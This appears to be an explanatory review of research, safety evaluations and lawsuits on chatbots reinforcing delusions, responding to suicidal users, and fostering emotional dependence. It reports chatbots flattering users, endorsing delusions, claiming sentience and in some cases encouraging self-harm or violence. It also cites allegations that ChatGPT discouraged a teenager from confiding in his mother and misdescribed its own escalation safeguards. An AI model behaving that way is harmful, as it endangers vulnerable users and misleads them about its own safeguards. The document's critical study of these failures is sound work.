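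Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives two figures, over 70% and over 80%, for the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy. That category includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do, so both figures are less alarming than they sound.

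The chatbots responded inconsistently when users were in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of them. The paper again gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

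These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that these chatbots were more sycophantic than they would have been with anyone else. It is much better evidence that chatbots affirm and elaborate on what users say during real delusional spirals, often over thousands of messages.

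In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used essentially the same logs to study who was influencing whom. They compared the feedback loop with a simpler explanation, in which the chatbot echoes the user but has little effect on what the user believes. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement raises the odds of further ones by an amount that fades over time. The model fitted the data significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

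Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded by half in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's largest effect was on its own later messages. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while its influence on users raised their odds of endorsing one by about 46%. If this is right, eliminating a chatbot's tendency to agree with users would solve only part of the problem. Developers would also need to test whether it can recover after endorsing a delusion.

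The study shows that one thing tends to follow another, but not that the first causes the second. An illness that was getting worse for other reasons could produce a similar pattern. The labelling may also exaggerate the link, because the AI that labelled each message could see the three messages before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might therefore have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

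### The 185 reports

Chat logs rarely show what happened to the user offline. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, using 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and another rater settled disagreements. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the reports.

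The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, appeared in 58 of these and persecutory beliefs in 35. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true number could be higher, because the reports were often brief and may have left validation out. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide and five harm to others.

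The sample consists of people who sought out a place to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. The questions probably influenced the answers too. Relatives filled in a form with direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious, and both were among the most common findings. Raters agreed only moderately on the central question of whether a report described delusions (kappa = 0.52). The Human Line Project also supplied logs to Moore and colleagues, so some people may be in both studies, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

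In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues say this may simply reflect growing chatbot use. But they also note that in April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

The update that OpenAI released on April 25 and soon withdrew combined the extra reward for users' thumbs-up ratings with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

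In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This matters for delusions because a thumbs-up can record a user's delight at a reply that affirms a grand theory, but not whether the user is much worse off a month later. OpenAI's pre-release trial had a similar weakness, since it relied on ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

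Besides flattering users, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and let more users test models before release. It also planned to let users choose among personalities, which could backfire because someone in a delusional spiral may well choose the most agreeable one.

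The update can't explain most of the reported harm, because it was available for only a few days, while the dates in Morrin and colleagues' reports span many months. If GPT-4o contributed to those cases, the versions before and after the update must have contributed too.

### How newer models respond

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and in December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that developers add safeguards against delusional outputs. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, from 18 users who had experienced delusions. For each user message, they gave the model being tested the conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and had it write the next reply. They returned to the original transcript for each new test, so the new model's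 replies never changed what the user wrote. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested for.

The table below gives results for the newest main models they tested from four developers, along with GPT-4o and the replies in the original conversations.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Attaches grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
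|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |

For each behaviour, the researchers tested parts of conversations in which the original chatbot had clearly shown it, so an ordinary user would see much lower rates of the harmful behaviours. This selection also makes the original replies a poor baseline for judging progress, and the researchers' retest of GPT-4o is a better one. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but endorsed delusions less than half as often in the retest. Part of the gap may come from ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which the retest left out.

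By that standard, GPT-5.4 was a very large improvement, and Claude Opus 4.7 also did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly less likely than GPT-4o to endorse a delusion, and Grok 4.20 was considerably more likely. The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, which confirms that the problem began before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies.

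The ranking warrants some caution. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour replies written in a style like its own. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research. Removing personal details sometimes left odd-sounding names that could have revealed to a model that it was being tested. All four developers have since released newer models.

The test probably understates the risk in long conversations. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Adding earlier messages also made GPT-5.4 more likely to show delusional behaviour. A developer that tests only short exchanges could easily miss these increases.

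### Whether "AI psychosis" is a new condition

The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The choice of term reflects a dispute among psychiatrists and psychologists over whether chatbots produce a new condition, trigger illness in people already vulnerable to it, or merely provide a new theme for the delusions of a known illness.

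Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, come closest to describing a new condition. They propose "AI-induced psychosis" as a working label for cases that involve bizarre delusions and dramatic changes in behaviour, as schizophrenia does, but rarely hallucinations. Their evidence comes largely from press reports and court documents, which tend to cover striking cases. They accept that the label may cover different conditions, including ordinary psychotic illness with AI as its theme, psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, and strongly held ideas that never amount to psychosis. The case for a distinct illness is therefore weak, and they leave open whether chatbots cause any of these conditions.

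On the second view, a chatbot acts on an existing vulnerability, much as sleep loss or a bereavement might. Dohnány and colleagues lean towards this view. Mehta and colleagues add that mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and that a chatbot might turn some of them into an illness by making people think about them more and believe them more firmly. The 185 reports offer some support. Among people describing their own experience, 54.7% had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8.4% had a psychotic disorder. The share with a psychiatric diagnosis across all reports, 32.4%, is probably too low because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. The raters also suspected a first episode of a new mental illness in 44.9% of all reports, but their agreement on this was low (kappa = 0.35).

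Sceptics argue that chatbots may feature in delusions without causing them, as earlier technologies did. Psychiatrists were writing about patients who believed in an "influencing machine" as early as 1919, and radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. A person who now believes that ChatGPT is conscious might, in an earlier decade, have believed that the television was sending them messages. Even when a chatbot agrees with a delusion, the person might have become just as ill if it had disagreed, since therapists often find that directly contradicting a delusion doesn't work.

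These views lead to different predictions. If chatbots only supply the subject matter, the number of people who develop psychosis should not rise as chatbot use spreads. If they are a trigger, it should rise, or people should become ill earlier, mainly among those already at risk. If this is a new condition, it should have its own course, such as a quick recovery once the person stops using the chatbot. None of the studies above followed patients over time or measured rates in the population, so they can't settle the dispute. For now, the trigger view seems the most plausible, since many of those affected had earlier mental-health problems and, in the chat logs, chatbots did things that could make a delusion worse.

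Even if the sceptics are right, the content of a delusion matters because it affects what people do and whom they blame. Soelberg might have become just as ill without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT told him that the symbols on a receipt were connected to his mother.

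## Suicide and self-harm

Some people in delusional spirals become suicidal, but many users mention suicide to a chatbot without being deluded, sometimes partway through a conversation about schoolwork. Self-harm is a wider category, since people may injure themselves without wanting to die. Developers intend their chatbots to discourage self-harm and direct users to outside help, but in the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots did not always do so.

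### How a chatbot should respond

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis services instead, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If only part of a request is dangerous, the model is meant to refuse that part and answer the rest with care. Training makes such replies likely but can't guarantee them, because the model still picks each token by probability. The model also has to recognise the danger, which is hard when someone planning suicide asks a question that many other people ask for ordinary reasons.

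Separate software looks for signs of serious risk. Because so few users are at risk in any week, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms, and making it stricter to reduce them means missing more people at risk. Clinicians face a similar problem. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which predictions based on known risk factors did only slightly better than chance. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) adds that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

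Chatbot software can transfer a user to a more cautious model when it detects a sensitive conversation. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had begun doing this. A transfer can't help anyone the detector misses, and it may come late. The new model also has to continue a conversation that may already contain bad replies.

A crisis referral directs the user to a hotline, an emergency service or a trusted person. In the United States the hotline is usually the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in distress can call or text at any hour. Referrals are easy to provide and probably help some people, but users can easily ignore them, as the technology newsletter Platformer has pointed out. A referral also doesn't prevent the chatbot from writing something harmful in its next message.

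A stricter chatbot could refuse to continue once suicide comes up. Morrin and colleagues warn against assuming that this is harmless. Psychotherapy patients tend to have poorer outcomes when treatment ends early or against their wishes, and a dropped crisis-line call can interrupt someone who was calming down. This evidence concerns human helpers, so it does not prove that any particular chatbot rule causes harm, but it is a good reason to test abrupt refusals before relying on them.

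The last safeguard is another person. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users were planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it wanted to respect users' privacy. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults that works as follows:

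1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

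The human check should prevent many false alarms, and users who fear exposure may accept an alert that leaves out what they wrote. But the feature protects only people who set it up beforehand, and the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate. Users can also remove the contact at any time. Even an hour's delay may be too long in an emergency. ChatGPT has separate parental alerts for teenagers.

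### Why long conversations are harder

ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, probably in part because the model's earlier concessions to the user stay in its input. The problem extends beyond mental health. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn.

Long conversations also give users more chances to steer the model away from its training, intentionally or not. Someone can offer an innocent reason for a dangerous question, and a model that accepts the reason once may keep answering on that basis. But a model that refuses everyone who gives such a reason would also turn away novelists, nurses and worried friends who are telling the truth.

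Signs of risk may also be spread over several chats. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are meant to address this: a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI reported that in tests of such cases, safe responses about suicide and self-harm rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI again gave no starting rate, so the rise could be from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

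The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone who isn't suicidal as if they were, or to overlook part of what a user at risk had said.

### What independent tests have found

The best-known early test is a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues. They took 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted into five levels of risk, and put each one 100 times to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then recorded whether each of the 9,000 responses answered the question directly.

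The chatbots did well on the questions with the lowest and highest risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. For the questions in between, the level of risk made no statistically significant difference to whether they answered. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions that could help a person carry out a suicide. The experts had presumably rated these questions below the top risk level.

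Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly (odds ratio 2.01), and Gemini was much less likely (0.09). If ChatGPT answered a given question directly half the time, these ratios would put Claude at about 67% and Gemini at about 8%. People looking for treatment or basic facts about suicide may also need a direct answer, so Gemini's lower rate does not necessarily make it the safest of the three.

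Elbarbary and colleagues consider this the most rigorous test of risk assessment in their review. The repetition is a strength because a model that gives a safe answer once may not do so the next time. But each question was asked without any earlier conversation, and none came from a person in distress. The study shows how three older models handled questions about suicide, but it provides much less evidence of how they would respond to someone who had confided in them for weeks.

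Other studies in the review also found that chatbots had trouble judging severity. In one, researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini descriptions of veterans at different levels of risk. The chatbots rated the most urgent cases lower than mental-health professionals did, and the least urgent cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which would overwhelm services and might discourage people from seeking help again.

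Products sold for mental health were not reliably better. None of 29 commercial mental-health chatbots gave an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. A chatbot that researchers designed around an established method of crisis intervention did well on measures such as emotional support and user satisfaction. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. That is plausible, but the studies used different measures and only a few tested clinically designed systems. There is also some evidence that products without a clinical design can help. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, although nobody could check this.

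There is less independent evidence on models released in 2026. The main source is DelusionEval, the test based on real delusional spirals. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in this test far more often than the newest models tested from other developers, but still failed to do so in 30% of cases. A reply could presumably fail this measure without encouraging self-harm, for example by offering only sympathy. The test also covers only a small group of users with delusions. No comparable independent results seem to be public for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

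### OpenAI's own scores

In October 2025 OpenAI published two evaluations of an updated version of GPT-5. An automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found that 91% of the new model's replies complied with OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the version released that August. Clinicians also rated replies to difficult conversations and, based on 630 responses, found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Because the two evaluations compare the new model with different earlier models, they support each other less than they might seem to.

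OpenAI chose the graders in both cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with the October results, says that language models graded the company's baseline safety tests. The clinicians came from a network OpenAI had assembled, and members of the same network had written ideal answers and advised the company on its approach. Their ratings were therefore not an outside audit, though they may still be accurate.

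The clinicians agreed in their verdicts on replies 71% to 77% of the time across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. The automated score of 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written standards, and another group of competent clinicians might have set somewhat different ones.

OpenAI has since adopted a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw it into unsafe replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. The table shows the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), alongside those for a set of difficult prompts based on real use. Sol is the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6.

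| Model | Difficult self-harm prompts | Simulated long conversations about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.4% | 90.5% |

In the long conversations, 14.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke policy, up from 2.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model when the company published these results in July 2026, but it scored worse than the two cheaper versions. On general mental health, Sol scored 99.1%, well above GPT-5.5's 82.0%, so a developer can evidently improve one kind of reply without improving another.

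A safety score per message can look more reassuring than it should. If a conversation has 20 replies, each with an independent 97.7% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. With an 85.6% chance per reply, it is about 96%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but the share of conversations with a failure can still be much higher than the share of messages that fail.

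Like OpenAI's earlier tests, these use deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI ran them without the separate detection software and other safeguards that protect users of the product. The scores can't be compared with October's 91% because the tests are different. They are most useful for comparing the models in the table, and they show a decline that OpenAI did not explain alongside the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in the simulated conversations, and that it made large gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Both results are encouraging, but Sol had scored well below GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in the year, so Astra could improve on Sol and still be less safe than GPT-5.4.

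### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. Towards the end of his life he lost his place on the school basketball team, moved to online schooling when a chronic illness worsened, and became withdrawn. After his death, his parents searched his phone and found long conversations with ChatGPT.

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco County Superior Court and submitted the chat logs as evidence. The case is ongoing, and the following account is the family's.

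Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it about suicidal thoughts in November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. The complaint alleges that from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. He survived more than one attempt in March and told ChatGPT about them. After one attempt it advised him to get medical attention, but a few hours later it discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts.

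The complaint describes other replies that kept Adam's family at a distance. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his brother had seen only the version of him that he chose to show. When Adam said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. In April he sent ChatGPT photographs of self-inflicted injuries. It encouraged him to seek care, then changed the subject when he insisted the injuries were minor. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note, told him he did not owe it to his parents to survive, and gave him technical advice about his plan shortly before he died.

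According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system scored Adam's messages for the likelihood of self-harm content and repeatedly flagged them, but the company did nothing. The family also alleges that OpenAI told the model to assume users had good intentions, and that this instruction overrode the model's crisis referrals in some conversations. They claim that before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations when it detected suicidal thoughts or planning.

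If the family is right about the flags, the software detected the danger, but this didn't lead to any action that could have brought in another person. That would then be the main weakness, and a more accurate detector would not have fixed it.

In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website. According to the filing, he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. One of OpenAI's several legal defences is that he broke its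 terms of use.

Much of both accounts could be true. ChatGPT may have made more than 100 referrals and also discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, and the number of referrals shows little about the conversations' overall effect. The complete logs could settle most of the dispute over what ChatGPT wrote, but they are weaker evidence about Adam's life outside the chat. OpenAI's claims about his history and his attempts to get help rely at least partly on what he told ChatGPT, and people in crisis may not describe their families or past accurately. The logs also cannot show whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently.

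### Other deaths, other failures

In February 2025 a 29-year-old American woman died by suicide. Five months later her parents discovered that she had spent months talking about her mental health with a ChatGPT persona that acted as a therapist. It had told her to seek more help, and some of these replies may have been close to what a developer would want. A human therapist who believed she was in immediate danger could have alerted someone able to intervene, but ChatGPT had no way to do this, so its advice could help only if she acted on it. Trusted Contact might now help someone in her position if they had enrolled.

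A 26-year-old American man died by suicide in August 2025, and his family's representatives sued OpenAI that November. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT had told him that it would escalate only "imminent plans with specifics" to the authorities, and nobody intervened when he later gave it such details. OpenAI had said in August that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the allegation is accurate, ChatGPT described a safeguard that did not exist, and a user who believed it might have expected someone to come. A model can be wrong about its own operation because it generates statements on that subject the same way it generates any other text.

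Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say he had no history of mental-health problems. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical discussions that gave him a hopeless view of life. This kind of risk may be harder to detect, because software that looks for personal distress or explicit plans could easily misclassify such a conversation as a school assignment. Stopping all teenagers from discussing philosophy would be a poor solution. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit filed in October 2026. If they are correct, the conversations took place after OpenAI's October 2025 improvements.

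### Testing whole conversations

Most safety tests give a model a single message or a short script and grade its last reply. This works well for obvious dangers, such as a direct request for instructions, but badly when the risk builds over weeks. Suppose a user mentions in the first week that he has stopped seeing his friends, says in the third that he is giving away things he loves, and asks in the fourth for help with a warm letter thanking his sister for everything. A friendly, helpful reply would pass a test that included only the letter request, but anyone who had read the whole conversation would ask him whether he was thinking about suicide.

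A trajectory-based test grades a conversation turn by turn, recording when a model first writes something unsafe, whether it recovers, and how early it offers help. For example, two models might each give two unsafe replies in a 12-turn conversation, so both score 83% per message. The first gives them on turns 3 and 4 and then corrects itself, while the second gives them on turns 11 and 12, as the user's condition worsens. A test that grades only the final reply would pass the first model and fail the second, but it would miss the first model's early mistakes.

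Morrin and colleagues describe several tests of this kind. Psychosis-bench uses 12-turn scenarios, and an AI judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. The first scale runs from challenging a delusion to amplifying it, and the second from refusing to help with something harmful to encouraging it. The judge also counts how often the model offers help. SIM-VAIL combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance that a belief is true, to create 30 kinds of simulated user. Each conversation runs for up to 10 turns.

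Developers have begun to do this too. In October 2025 OpenAI published a 40-turn test of whether its models would give instructions for suicide or self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 became less safe as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic published results from multi-turn conversations that December, but reported only overall rates, so readers can't tell at what point a model began to fail.

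It also matters whether the simulated user can react. In a fixed script, the user's next message is the same whatever the model writes, so the test can't show whether a reply would calm the user or make things worse. OpenAI's newer simulations avoid this problem by having a language model play the user, but it could behave quite unlike a suicidal person, which would make the results less realistic.

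Even the longest of these tests is short compared with the conversations that worry clinicians, which can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues suggest checking short tests against complete transcripts from real users. They also warn that a fixed set of test prompts loses its value once developers train on it, because a model can learn to pass the test without becoming safer elsewhere.

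Even a long transcript cannot reliably show a user's condition, because two people can write the same sentence while one is calm and the other is in danger. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what happens to users as well as what the chatbot writes. After a conversation, volunteers could report how agitated they felt and how strongly they wanted to continue, and researchers could ask how they slept that night. For the most serious outcomes, researchers could link transcripts to records of hospital admissions and self-harm, with patients' consent. Such a study would need strict privacy protections and many participants, but it could test whether users of models with better scores come to less harm.

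## Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence rarely looks like an emergency. Researchers studying it have to distinguish dependent users from the many who use a chatbot heavily or are fond of it without coming to harm.

Seeking company or comfort from AI is fairly common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults about to take part in a trial. Over the previous year, a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, including 8% who did so every week and 4% who did so every day. Most of them had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Signs of trouble seem much rarer, since OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment.

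### How researchers measure it

Most studies rely on questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The first measures emotional dependence with five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. They include "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". Participants rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and their score is the average. The second measures problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Its 11 statements include "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success", and others cover lost sleep and hiding the extent of one's use from family.

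Neither questionnaire measures hours of use. A programmer who keeps ChatGPT open all day could score near the minimum, while someone who talks to it for 20 minutes a night and panics during an outage could score high. The questionnaires don't perfectly separate heavy use from dependence, though. If the programmer strongly agreed with needing the chatbot to be available and strongly disagreed with the other four statements, their average would be 1.8, which is above the 1.45 that participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged after a week.

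Ordinary attachment is also different from dependence. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people grow attached to celebrities, sports teams and fictional characters, none of which can answer them. In a close relationship, they write, two people influence each other strongly, often, in many kinds of activity and over a long time. Conversations with a chatbot can be frequent and varied and continue for years, but the influence runs mostly one way because a chatbot has no real needs for the user to meet. Users therefore miss the benefits of looking after someone else. A person may enjoy the conversations and feel sad when they end without being dependent. The more worrying signs are severe distress when the chatbot is unavailable and neglect of other people.

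### Design features that may foster it

Several features of chatbots could encourage dependence, but researchers have tested some of them much better than others. Constant availability may encourage it because users can get a reply at any hour and return to the same subject as often as they like. Prompts to continue, such as a question at the end of a reply, may also make a conversation harder to leave. Developers can have commercial reasons to want long conversations. According to Smith and colleagues, Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns in a session, and the average rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. None of the trials described below varied availability or prompts to continue separately, so the evidence that these two features encourage dependence comes largely from comparisons with social media and games.

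The evidence on claims of feeling and on memory is better. After their survey, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which directly alters a model's internal activity, to make the open model Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The model's behavior ranged from joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had life experiences to being formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

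Compared with the cold settings, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, and the warmest put some people off. The median commercial or open model released in 2025 fell between the unaltered Llama and the moderately warm setting, so chatbots already on the market may not be far from the level that produces the most attachment. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. The warm settings combined humour, self-disclosure and claims of feeling, so the trial can't show how much the claims of feeling alone mattered.

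### The 28-day trial

The best-known study of dependence on ChatGPT is a randomised trial that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 US adults and asked them to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 completed the study. The team randomly assigned participants to one of three versions:

- Text, with ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour.
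- A neutral voice, with instructions to be formal and efficient and to keep emotions in check.
- An engaging voice, with instructions to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions.

They also randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some received an impersonal one, and the rest could discuss anything. Combined with the earlier assignment, this made nine groups of about 109 people.

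The table gives the main results in points on each scale, after adjusting for people's starting scores, age, gender and time spent with ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Contact with people (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | Not significant | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.04 |
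| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | Not significant | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. The voice versions, which sound more human, were associated with less dependence than text, the opposite of what many people would expect. This advantage faded among people who talked for longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice reported less contact with people and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

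Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month across all nine groups. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could reflect the season or the holidays. Most participants used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

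### The survey and conversation analysis

The same team studied ordinary use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, and no person read them. The classifiers looked for signs such as affection, loneliness or requests for support. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version. The team also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were among the heaviest users of voice. Only a minority of these heavy users, and of the other respondents, considered ChatGPT a friend.

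OpenAI's summary of the research described emotional engagement as rare, which is fair for most users, but for a small group it was routine. Among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers used to detect emotional engagement, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. When Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months, signs of emotional engagement mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased for some people. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase. The data date from late 2024 and early 2025 at the latest, before OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats.

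### What random assignment can show

Random assignment supports causal claims about a chatbot's style because people cannot choose the style that suits them. A lonely participant was as likely to be assigned text as an engaging voice. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the most likely explanation is the version they used.

In an early sample of ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where participants couldn't choose between voice and text, text produced the most emotional exchanges. People who want an intimate conversation may prefer to have it aloud, which could explain the higher rates in ordinary voice conversations even if voice itself doesn't make people more emotional.

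The same problem affects the trial's results on time spent using ChatGPT. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day, but they chose how much longer to spend. A man whose marriage broke down in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier, even if the conversations had no effect on his loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start would not correct for this, because the breakdown came later. To test the effect of time spent directly, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for longer than others.

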